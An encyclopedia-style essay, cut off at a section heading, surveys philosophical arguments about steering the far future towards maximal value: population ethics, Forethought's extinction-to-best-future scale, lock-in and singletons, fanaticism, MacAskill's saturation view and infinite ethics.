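# Optimising the universe for the good: what it would take to steer intelligence towards value at cosmic scale

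## What it means to optimise the universe for the good

Optimising the universe for the good means deliberately shaping the very long-term future so that as much of the reachable universe as possible is good. The proposal comes from moral philosophy and from speculation about humanity's distant prospects, and its contributors include utilitarian philosophers, AI theorists and consciousness researchers. They disagree about what a good universe would contain, but agree that a civilisation able to leave its home planet could decide how to use an enormous amount of matter and energy, and that some uses would be far better than others.

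Any version of the proposal has three parts: an objective, resources, and lasting influence. The objective defines what counts as good and how separate goods add up. The resources are the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Influence has to last because a choice made now affects a distant galaxy only if something (an institution, a population, a machine, a settled set of values) preserves the choice until somebody arrives there. Success with one part does not make up for failure with another. For example, a civilisation with lasting power over many galaxies but a mistaken objective would repeat the mistake in all of them.

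Ordinary altruism can leave most of this unsettled. Someone who pays for vaccines meets a need that almost every moral view recognises, and the people who benefit are alive now or soon will be. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) expects many efforts of this kind to have good long-term knock-on effects too. But the donor does not choose vaccines for their effect on other star systems and, unlike someone planning for those systems, needs no opinion on whether a thousand short lives are better than ten long ones.

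Keeping humanity alive is a separate aim too. MacAskill distinguishes Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. A civilisation could last for a billion years and still waste most of what it had. History gives some reason to take this seriously. *No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) points out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank. These arrangements followed from what people believed, not from scarcity, and the wrong was often not obvious even to the victims.

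Nobody would need to steer the future towards value if it were going to turn out well anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this the easy eutopia view, on which society would reach a nearly best outcome across a wide variety of possible futures without anyone aiming at it. The most attractive version rests on a picture they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. In this picture, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer.

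Such a world could have flaws that are hard to see at first, and the Forethought essay suggests several. The population might be a tiny fraction of what the available resources could have supported, and nobody in a small, happy society would miss the people who never existed. Digital minds might be owned as property and do most of the work, without pain but far worse off than they could have been. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. In each case, the inhabitants could be content and see no reason to change anything.

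These examples draw on rival moral views that no single person holds together, so the length of the list proves little. The argument needs the further claim that most plausible views, taken one at a time, contain some demanding requirement that a contented society could easily fail to meet. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend that claim and conclude that easy eutopia is probably wrong. They also allow that a narrow target can still be hit, and compare the task to sailing for a small island, which a ship with good navigation or an expedition of several boats can find. If their argument succeeds, it gives a reason to aim for the target, but it doesn't settle whether aiming would work.

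The project also does not depend on a particular theory of morality. A person can care about long-run outcomes without accepting consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, and MacAskill does not claim that anyone should maximise the good by whatever means. The project does not require moral realism, the belief in objective facts about value, either. An anti-realist can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

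### Where the idea comes from

The oldest ingredient is classical utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham and his successors held that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, no matter whose it is or when it occurs. In 1995 the British philosopher David Pearce proposed an engineering programme based on a related ethic. *The Hedonistic Imperative*, his manifesto on the website HedWeb, predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering, and that matter and energy will be the raw material for beings who love life perpetually. Pearce is not a classical utilitarian. Ludwig Raal, who interviewed him, describes his position as negative utilitarianism, which puts relieving suffering before creating happiness. The manifesto both predicts and advocates the end of suffering, yet leaves its adoption or rejection to social policy.

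The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the cosmic scale in 2003 with the idea of astronomical waste, the loss of all the worthwhile lives that unused stars could have supported. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, rather than on a list of goods written by its programmers.

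A third group of writers came to the subject from the study of consciousness. Michael Edward Johnson, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Romeo Stevens incorporated the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a non-profit that studies the qualities of conscious experience, in December 2018, but the relevant texts are older and began as the founders' independent work. Johnson's short 2016 book, summarised in QRI Wiki's *PrincipiaQualia*, treats valence, how good or bad an experience feels to the one having it, as a property that science could measure. He holds that research on valence will not by itself settle "how to use the atoms in our light-cone" (the region we could ever influence), but that no good answer is likely without it. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, asked how minds could be happy all the time and still stay economically competitive with pure replicators, his term for intelligences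 that copy themselves and are indifferent to how anything feels. Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, then made the contest between consciousness and such replicators the centre of ethics.

In the *Better Futures* series, published in August 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as survival itself. They decline to describe the ideal end state. MacAskill thinks that people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and he aims instead for "viatopia", a condition from which society could steer itself towards a near-best outcome. Pearce and the QRI writers are much more willing to say what should be maximised, and this difference figures in most of the disputes about the project.

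### Wellbeing and populations

On most views, a good universe is at least partly one in which lives go well, and philosophers have three main accounts of what that means. Hedonism holds that only conscious experience matters to wellbeing, with positive experience making a life better and negative experience making it worse. Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* goes further and defines value itself as a mode of experience that biology can maximise. The objective list view adds goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which improve a life beyond how they feel. Preference satisfactionism holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, in some suitable sense of wanting.

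For most present purposes, the three accounts recommend much the same help, because money, health and education tend to bring pleasant experiences, objective goods and satisfied desires all at once. Researchers at Forethought regard this agreement as an accident of present conditions. A civilisation that could design minds from scratch could build beings in permanent bliss with no knowledge, friends or autonomy. A hedonist may see these beings as the best possible use of resources, but on an objective list view they may be worth almost nothing. The hedonist would in turn see the rich, striving, sociable lives favoured by the objective list view as a tremendous waste.

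Even with a theory of wellbeing, we need a way to compare populations of different sizes. Three families of view on this are prominent in population ethics. The total view adds up everybody's wellbeing. Critical-level views set a positive level of wellbeing, then add the amount by which each life exceeds it and subtract the amount by which each life falls short. Variable-value views combine the total with the average.

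These views can rank the same populations very differently. Suppose that the same resources could support either ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 units each, or a trillion people with 2 units each. Total wellbeing is one trillion units in the first case and two trillion in the second, so the larger population is better on the total view. On a critical-level view with the level set at 5, the smaller population scores ten billion times 95, or 950 billion. Each life in the larger population falls 3 units short of that level, so the total is minus three trillion, which is worse than the zero scored by an empty world, even though every life is mildly worth living. On a variable-value view, either population could be better, depending on how much weight the view gives to average wellbeing, which is 100 in the smaller population and 2 in the larger.

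Length of life raises the same difficulty. If most future minds are programs that run happily for one task and then stop, then on the total view, creating vast numbers of them may be good, while on a critical-level view, each brief life may count as a loss. At the scale of a galaxy, the choice between these theories can determine whether the entire future counts as good or bad.

### Singletons and lock-in

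Influence over the far future depends on who can make decisions and whether anyone can later undo them. Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the extreme case of concentrated decision-making. His note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

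A singleton is a broader concept than world government. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself, for example by telling its followers to favour one another until everyone else found it worthwhile to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton may contain great variety, as a liberal state does. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve coordination problems at the scale of a civilisation, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no healthier neighbour to overtake it or take in its refugees.

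Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions control the future and later generations can hardly change them. A singleton could produce it, and Bostrom thinks one might remain stable forever if it could use surveillance and mind control to suppress every internal challenge. But a world republic that held real elections would be a singleton without locked-in values. Lock-in could also happen with no single authority in charge, if the first settlers to reach other star systems kept whatever they claimed. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect early settlers to claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available, so a careless rule for dividing them could have permanent effects. They also worry that a generation will lock in its unreflective values simply because it is the first with the power to do so.

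Lock-in is awkward for anyone who wants a good universe. Values that drift away within a few centuries will never shape a galaxy, so some durability is necessary, but it would also preserve any errors in those values.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Comparing whole futures requires a unit of value, which Forethought defines by fixing two points. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has the value 0. A best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has the value 1, which therefore represents exceptional success rather than perfection. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value above 0.9, and a mostly-great future has a value above 0.5.

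Other futures get their values from comparisons with gambles. Suppose the choice is between a future F for certain and a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If a moral view judges F and the lottery equally good when p is 0.3, then F is worth 0.3 on that view. A future is therefore worth less than 0.5 exactly when an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than that future for certain. Futures worse than extinction get negative values by the same reasoning. If an even chance of F or the best feasible future is just as good as certain extinction, F is worth −1.

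The method works only for moral views whose rankings of gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects, so someone who finds certain futures incomparable cannot use the scale. The ranking must also be transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if one future ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into two prospects, with the same probability, does not change their order.

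Equal increases in score are equally valuable, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses into the mostly-great range. A world with a low score can still be wonderful. On some views, a common-sense utopia might score 0.01 and still be incomparably better than the present.

Many readers will balk at the claim that common-sense utopia is worth less than half of what is feasible, because it means that a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity would be preferable to that utopia. Plenty of people would refuse the toss, but the way the scale is defined means they cannot attribute their refusal to caution and still value common-sense utopia below 0.5. If their considered moral view ranks the safe future above the gamble, then on that view the safe future is worth more than 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede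 that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious on this definition of value. They argue for it from what plausible moral views imply at very large scales, where people have had little practice using their intuitions.

Anyone carrying out this project would have to choose what to maximise, find a way to measure it, and estimate the resources within reach. They would then have to decide what to create with those resources, and whether to work first on survival or on a better course for the future. Good values would have to persist under competition, someone would have to settle who decides and when, and the project would need safeguards against the harm that maximising can do.

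## Choosing what to maximise

"Maximise the good" has no definite meaning without four assumptions. Outcomes must be comparable. It must also make sense to say how much better one outcome is than another, because a civilisation acting under uncertainty has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. The value of a whole must depend systematically on its parts, or nobody could work out what a billion galaxies are worth from what happens in each. Finally, something must make outcomes good, either an objective fact or a standard that somebody accepts. Philosophers dispute all four assumptions, and how hard it is to achieve a good universe depends partly on who is right.

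### Comparing, measuring and adding

Forethought's scale from extinction to the best feasible future rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a moral view's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, some function v gives each outcome a number, and one gamble ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average of v is higher. Any function av + b, where a is positive, represents the same ranking. The zero and the unit can therefore be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale, and only comparisons between differences in value are meaningful.

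MacAskill concedes that completeness, the requirement to rank every pair of futures, is "a very substantive assumption". Someone might compare a galaxy of long-lived contemplatives with a galaxy of short-lived, brilliant artists and judge neither better. They might still judge neither better if the contemplatives gained one extra happy day. In that case the original two galaxies can't be equally good, because any improvement would break a tie. If many pairs can't be ranked, there may be no best future, only a large group of futures that no other future beats, and the project would be reduced to picking one of them.

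Continuity also rules out the common view that no amount of happiness could make up for one life of torture. People who hold this view would not accept any chance of the torture, however small, for the sake of more happiness, whereas continuity requires that some chance be small enough to accept.

*Against population ethics*, which began as comments on a draft of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, takes the more radical view that we shouldn't rank worlds at all. It treats rating whole populations as a bizarre exercise that may itself produce some of the field's paradoxes. But a civilisation that can settle other galaxies will bring about one population or another whatever it does, and without any ranking it would have no grounds for preferring a happy one to a miserable one. Some comparisons are therefore unavoidable, though it doesn't follow that every pair of futures is comparable.

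The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require value to add up across people or places. A view that valued each future by the square root of its total happiness would satisfy all of them. Addition needs a further principle, separability, which says that people unaffected by a choice should not bear on which option is better. Formally, if a population Q exists either way, P is better than P′ exactly when P together with Q is better than P′ together with Q. Without separability, the happiness of the ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to create new people today. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard technical axioms, only critical-level views satisfy separability (the total view is the case where the critical level is zero). Anyone who accepts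 those axioms but rejects critical-level views must therefore allow unaffected people to bear on which option is better.

Some writers reject adding up everyone's welfare impartially. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that we should care about the future because it continues our own pattern, and objects to sacrificing today's social fabric for a large hypothetical population. On such a theory, we may owe little to a galaxy of happy people who don't continue our pattern.

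### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realism is most appealing when a whole society is wrong. If everyone in a slave-owning society can approve of slavery and still be wrong, something other than their opinions must make them wrong. Pain is another reason to accept realism, since its badness seems to lie in the experience and not in anyone's judgement of it. Anti-realists answer that informed people still disagree about ethics, that we can explain the world scientifically without moral facts, and that evolution and upbringing would have produced strong moral convictions whether or not such facts existed. Realists can reply that no instrument detects mathematical truths either, and the dispute remains open.

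If realism is true, there is a correct answer to discover about what to maximise, but people might not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct view would strike most people as very weird, even alien. Internalists hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it, so people who dislike where an argument leads may prefer not to hear it. Externalists hold that a person can have the belief without being motivated by it, so a whole society could learn the truth and carry on as before.

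If anti-realism is true, there is no single target for everyone to discover. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it, so maximising the good means satisfying your own preferences. A more sophisticated version appeals to the preferences you would have after ideal reflection, but then someone has to choose the process of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an objectively correct process would bring back the kind of fact that subjectivists doubted, while processes that people chose for themselves would probably lead them to different preferences. They compare reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

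The project can survive this, but in an altered form. Anyone optimising the universe would be promoting the reflective preferences of some person or group, and could not tell dissenters that they had overlooked a fact. People would have to bargain over disagreements that a realist would hope to settle by inquiry. The goal might also become more modest, since a subjectivist may care mainly that friends and family live well and that the rest of the future isn't abjectly bad, which is much easier to achieve than a near-best universe. In a comment under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay, MacAskill says that if different beings did not converge on reflection, his own considered preferences would probably be closer to common sense, and less would be at stake.

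The same comment mentions a way very different minds might still agree. An experience's value could be part of its nature, so that anyone who has a good experience is inclined to believe it is good. Humans, aliens and machines would then share a source of evidence, though only about the part of value that lies in experience.

### Why most views are hard to satisfy

Accepting comparability and numerical value leaves open how much of the range of likely futures would count as a success. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the futures that could follow survival if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view fussy if it counts very few of these futures, say under 1%, as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many.

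Moorhouse and MacAskill start with linear views, such as total utilitarianism, on which twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. On these views, a mostly-great future must use most of the reachable resources, and use them in the right way. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. If each parcel of resources contributes independently to the total, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit, and the ideal future repeats it everywhere. They think that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than almost all the others. If few likely uses are even half as efficient as the best one, a civilisation could fill the universe with free and happy people and still miss out on most of the possible value.

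A bounded view, on which total value cannot exceed some limit, may be no more forgiving in practice than a linear one, because the limit may apply to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose that the value of w units of good lives is w/(w + 1), which approaches 1 as w grows. In an otherwise empty universe, contributing two units instead of one raises the gain from 0.50 to 0.67, so the second unit adds much less than the first. If a million units already exist elsewhere, both gains are tiny, but the gain from two units is almost exactly twice the gain from one. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity's share of the universe is such a stretch, so the bounded view behaves much like a linear one.

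To avoid this result, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. These difference-making views have the odd defect that they can rank an option above one with a better spread of total value, which philosophers call a violation of stochastic dominance. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Option A adds 12 units in either case, giving a total of 12 or 22. Option B adds 22 units if the rest contains 0 and 3 if it contains 10, giving a total of 22 or 13. B has the better spread because its worse total is higher than A's and its better total is the same. But if contributions count only up to 12 units, A scores 12 and B averages 7.5, so A ranks higher.

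A difference-making view can combine good things with bad ones by separate or joint aggregation. Separate aggregation applies the curve above to the goods and the bads individually, then subtracts. Joint aggregation subtracts first and applies the curve to the remainder. Suppose bads follow the same curve as goods, but with negative value, and compare a future of ten units of good and one of bad with a future of five units of good and none of bad. Separate aggregation gives the first future 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second 0.83. Joint aggregation gives the first future 0.90, the value of nine units, and the second still 0.83, so the ranking reverses.

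Aggregating goods and bads separately makes a view extremely sensitive to suffering. Suppose a common-sense utopia around a single star is already worth 0.5, halfway to the upper limit of 1, as people with modest ambitions would want. If civilisation fills all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable star systems but puts one of them to bad use, the goods come to almost exactly 1 and the bad system, weighted equally, subtracts 0.5. The total falls just short of mostly great. The same fraction of global wealth, at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or have no limit, an even smaller quantity of them is enough.

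Joint aggregation is the only arrangement that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider easygoing, and they think it has serious faults. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel some larger number of happy galaxies. On this view, adding a utopia around one more star would lift the future from as bad as extinction to mostly great. If the view has no lower limit on badness, it also tends to favour human extinction. For example, if the worst future scores −10,000 and the best scores 1, a greater than one in 10,000 chance of the worst outweighs near-certainty of the best. If the view does have a lower limit, in a bad enough world it can recommend a 50–50 gamble between vastly more suffering and just enough good to cancel the existing suffering.

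### Weak points in the argument

For linear views, the argument depends mostly on the efficiency premise, which is plausible but unproven. Nobody knows which uses of a star system are likely, or how their value per unit is distributed. Moorhouse and MacAskill partly answer this by arguing that someone who is uncertain whether the distribution is fat-tailed should expect a fat tail, because the extreme possibilities dominate the average. But the number of likely uses that would fall below half the best efficiency still depends on how probable and how extreme those possibilities are.

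The argument that universe-wide bounded views reduce to linear ones assumes that the rest of the universe is large but finite. If the rest of the universe contains infinitely many good lives of the relevant kind, total value may already be at its limit. Humanity's contribution would then be zero on an ordinary numerical scale, and every choice would be equally good.

The survey of bounded views may also be incomplete. In the comments on the summary, a reader, OscarD, suggested multiplying people's average welfare by a concave function of their number. On this rule, one bad star system among 10<sup>22</sup> hardly changes the average, and one more happy system cannot change the whole future from worthless to excellent. MacAskill identified this as a variable-value view that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed, and agreed that it avoids such sudden changes. He objected that it must concern only the difference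 humanity makes, that it violates separability, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good. The separability objection applies to every view that caps value. The extinction objection is harder to dismiss, and it arises because OscarD also allowed badness to be unlimited.

The argument also uses intuitions unevenly. Strange consequences count against easygoing views, but fussy views have them too, such as preferring the coin toss with extinction to common-sense utopia. A reader who finds the coin toss harder to accept than the tipping problem could reasonably use the same argument against fussy views. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse grants that some easygoing positions are coherent. For example, a person might want only that their own neighbourhood of the universe suits their taste and that the rest contains no moral horrors. He thinks such views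 are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

Uncertainty between moral views doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose one unbounded view and two bounded ones each have a probability of one third, and common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on the other two. Its average score is 0.53, so it just counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because of what it would have implied in the 1920s, when astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight in familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been.

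Their preferred comparison methods give unbounded views more influence when every option is better than extinction. They also mention a counterargument that someone who did not know how large the world was would want unbounded views to govern the worlds where the most value was possible. Such views might then have little influence in a world as limited as this one.

### Value as a product of factors

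Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model of how a single flaw could ruin a future. In their model, value is the product of N independent factors, such as how well a society treats digital minds or whether its population ethics is sound, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

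The chance that the product V exceeds some level x is

P(V > x) = 1 − x · Σ (ln 1/x)<sup>k</sup> / k!, summing from k = 0 to N − 1.

With five factors, the mean is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, and the 75th percentile is 0.034. Forethought's essay gives 0.48 for the best feasible future, but that is the 99.9th percentile. Elsewhere the essay defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 under the formula. A mostly-great future must exceed half the best feasible value. Using the 99.99th percentile, that threshold is 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures exceed it. Using the 99.9th, it is 0.24, and about 1.6% do. Five factors therefore make a view fussy by the 1% standard only if the 99.99th percentile defines the best feasible future.

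| Number of factors | Mean value | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

Both the number of factors and their independence are guesses. A society that reasons well about population ethics will probably reason well about digital minds too. If the five factors always took the same value, the mean would rise from 1/32 to 1/6 and about 13% of futures would be mostly great, even though the average of each factor would be unchanged. Moorhouse makes the general point in the comments on the summary that correlation alone can dramatically improve the expected value of the future.

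The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction. A better version would let just one factor go negative, running from −1 for lives full of suffering to 1 for lives full of joy, while the others measure things like scale and durability. If more than one could go negative, two negative factors would multiply to a positive one. With this change, the model's mean value is zero, and half of its futures are worse than extinction. Raising a factor is also no longer always safe, because doubling the scale of a bad future makes it twice as bad. Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill omitted negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are unlikely or unimportant.

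Carl Shulman, whose 2012 essay introduced the word "hedonium", raised a different problem in the comments on the summary. If value is the product of very many factors, even a successful intervention leaves many of them wrong. It might raise the future from 10<sup>−10</sup> of its potential to 10<sup>−9</sup>, but that tenfold gain is nearly worthless compared with a success in a world where things tend to go right. On this reasoning, most of the benefit comes from protecting the less fragile worlds. MacAskill agreed that this holds for a hundred factors but thought it might not for five. He added that interventions could target cases where society has everything right except one factor. He also accepted a version of Shulman's point for worlds that are promising because people would converge on good values. He rejected it for worlds that are promising only because an easygoing moral view happens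 to be true, since that requires comparing stakes between moral theories.

OscarD questioned the scale. If most value lies in the best 0.01% of futures, a "best feasible future" is far from the top, and scores measured against it leave out the futures that matter most.

### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that human value is complex, meaning that people care about many things that no short formula captures, and fragile, meaning that omitting even one of them could make the future worthless. *Value is Fragile* describes a mind with almost all of human value except boredom. The mind finds one optimal experience and repeats it across the reachable universe until the end of time. Yudkowsky concluded that the future would contain almost nothing of value unless it inherited human morality in detail.

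Katja Grace replied that it doesn't seem so hard to specify something much better than endless repetition. Yudkowsky's example removes a component entirely rather than getting it slightly wrong. In the five-factor model, if every factor scores 0.9, the product is 0.59, more than 90% of the best feasible 0.64. If four score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.05, the product is 0.03. So a civilisation could survive many small errors and still fail because of one omission, and the case for fragility depends on how likely an omission is.

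### Tiny chances of vast value

Linear views have an uncomfortable consequence that philosophers call fanaticism. However good a guaranteed outcome is, and however small a probability p, some possible outcome is so good that a chance p of it is better than the guarantee. For example, one option might guarantee a common-sense utopia around one star, while another offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. If the near-best future fills 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, each as good as that utopia, the gamble is worth about 10<sup>17</sup> times as much as the guarantee. On the total view, the gamble can be better even if losing means vast suffering instead of extinction.

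The best defence of fanaticism is a chain of attractive trades. The first trade exchanges a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. Each later trade multiplies the welfare by ten again and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone who wants to stop along the way needs to explain what is wrong with the next trade.

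A bound on value gives a reason to refuse gambles on very small probabilities. If the best possible outcome is worth V<sub>max</sub> and extinction is worth 0, a guaranteed outcome B is better than a chance p of any outcome, with extinction otherwise, whenever p is less than V(B)/V<sub>max</sub>. Ignoring very small probabilities would also block such gambles, but it violates the axioms used to assign numbers to value. A third response, which MacAskill mentions, is to keep value linear and accept that a fanatical gamble has the better prospect, but hold that taking it is wrong. This makes the theory easier to accept, but it still implies that the tiny chance is worth more, which many people find absurd.

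### Value that rewards variety

A bound is more convincing if it has a rationale beyond avoiding fanaticism. *The Saturation View* proposes one. MacAskill compares a world of very many excellent and very different lives with a world of the same number of lives, all exact copies of the best one. Most theories favour the copies. To see why, suppose every life in the varied world were raised to the welfare of its best life. This would be an improvement, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world would have the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so if only welfare levels matter, the two would be equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. If technology could duplicate minds at will, the ideal future on most theories would consist of copies of a single life.

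MacAskill thinks this is a mistake. Few people would choose to spend an enormously long life reliving their single best moment, even if they could never get bored, and he argues that the same preference for variety should apply across lives. On his view, every experience belongs to a type, and similar types lie near each other in a landscape of possible experiences. Additional welfare of one type adds less and less value to its part of the landscape, and the value of that part has an upper limit.

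MacAskill illustrates the idea with a grid of nine cells. Welfare of one type spreads evenly over its own cell and the adjacent ones, and a cell with intensity x has a value of x/(x + 1). Suppose a corner type has 8 units of welfare and the edge type beside it has 6. The first adds 2 units to each of four cells, and the second adds 1 unit to each of six. The four cells where they overlap have intensity 3 and are worth 0.75 each, while the other two have intensity 1 and are worth 0.5 each, so the total is 4. Adding 4 units of suffering in another corner subtracts 0.5 from each of four cells, which reduces the total to 2. No quantity of a single type can be worth 6 or more, but a varied world can approach 9.

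The full theory has far more types, and its curve stays almost straight until near-duplicates become extremely numerous, so in ordinary situations it behaves much like the total view. It avoids fanaticism because, beyond some point in the chain of trades, ten times as much welfare can only mean more copies of experiences that the world already has in abundance. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent ones. Barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the landscape, however many there are. MacAskill admits that he included this limit partly to get the right answer, although he also argues for it independently.

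Critics have attacked the starting point, that variety is valuable in itself. *The reified referent* allows that variety could be useful as a means, for instance in exploration, but warns that valuing it could widen the range of experiences beyond tranquil ones, which would worry anyone who cares most about suffering. A commenter under MacAskill's follow-up to *The Saturation View* suggested that good relationships may need people who differ from each other. If so, a civilisation would have a reason to copy whole communities or improved Earths instead of individuals, which seems less bad. Elliott Thornley objected that moving from copies to variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replied that anyone who values nature or art for its own sake already accepts such trade-offs.

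Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues more broadly that people discover what is worth caring about by living, and that no one can map and score it beforehand. A defender of the theory could reply that its ranking of worlds might be correct even if nobody can calculate it. That would save the theory, but it would not help a civilisation that wanted to use it as a plan.

MacAskill considers very bad worlds the most serious difficulty. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then in a world already full of a certain torment, adding vastly more of it makes things almost no worse, and one new minor pleasure could justify it. An objection on Forethought's newsletter gives the example of infinitely many people moving from bliss to torment so that one person could eat an M&M. If suffering instead adds up without limit, fanaticism returns, because a minute chance of enough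 suffering outweighs a nearly certain utopia. MacAskill leans towards saturation with a very distant lower limit, which makes trades like the M&M case rare but still possible.

If the view is even roughly right, it makes a great future harder to reach. MacAskill points out that a universe of joyful and diverse lives could miss most of the available value if they were all human in origin and inspiration. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that leaving out variety is disastrous, but it also casts some doubt on his conclusion, because a civilisation that faithfully inherited human tastes might never create the stranger kinds of mind that most of the available value requires.

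### Infinite value

The universe may be infinite, in which case we can't compare outcomes by simply adding up the value in them. If infinitely many happy people already exist, ending a famine adds a finite amount to an infinite total and leaves it unchanged. If there is infinite suffering as well, the total is undefined. A total utilitarian would also have to prefer any chance of infinite happiness, however small, to any certain but finite good.

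The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, replaces the single symbol ∞ with hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite sizes. He represents an endless sum by the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence defines an infinite number ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, which is twice as large, and adding 7 to one term of either sum increases the total by exactly 7. So on this method, ending the famine improves the world. Ord argues that the method also weakens a common reason for putting a bound on value. In the St Petersburg gamble, ever-larger prizes at ever-smaller probabilities give an infinite average, and on the standard theory a half chance of playing is worth as much as playing for certain. Some theorists avoided this result by putting a bound on value, which changed how they rank finite outcomes.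 Hyperreal averages would avoid the problem without a bound. Fanaticism is a separate reason for a bound, and Ord's mathematics does not remove it.

The method leaves some comparisons open. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … alternate between ever-larger positive and negative numbers. The sum is either (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2, depending on the choice of ultrafilter, which determines which positions in the sequence count. Ord treats a comparison as settled only if it comes out the same for every ultrafilter. Forethought adds that the order of addition matters. The sum has to start from a chosen point in space and work outwards, so moving happy planets slightly closer together can outweigh enormous additions of suffering.

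The Saturation View avoids these problems by giving every world, finite or infinite, an ordinary number between two limits, with no need for a starting point. But in an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every possible kind of experience may already occur infinitely often, so the whole landscape of possible experiences is full and nothing anyone does can improve it. MacAskill's draft suggests using hyperreals here as well, so that each new happy life adds an infinitesimal amount of value. He presents this as a minor repair that only breaks ties between worlds with the same ordinary value. In such a universe, however, every decision humanity ever makes would be between tied worlds, and the choice of ultrafilter could matter again.

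An infinite universe could change the practical implications of a linear view. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider classical utilitarians who try to raise the probability of creating infinite value instead of maximising finite happiness. They would try the most promising methods first, so additional resources would bring diminishing returns, and controlling every galaxy would matter less. The target would still be narrow, because very few civilisations would organise themselves around that goal by accident.

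## Measuring how good an experience is

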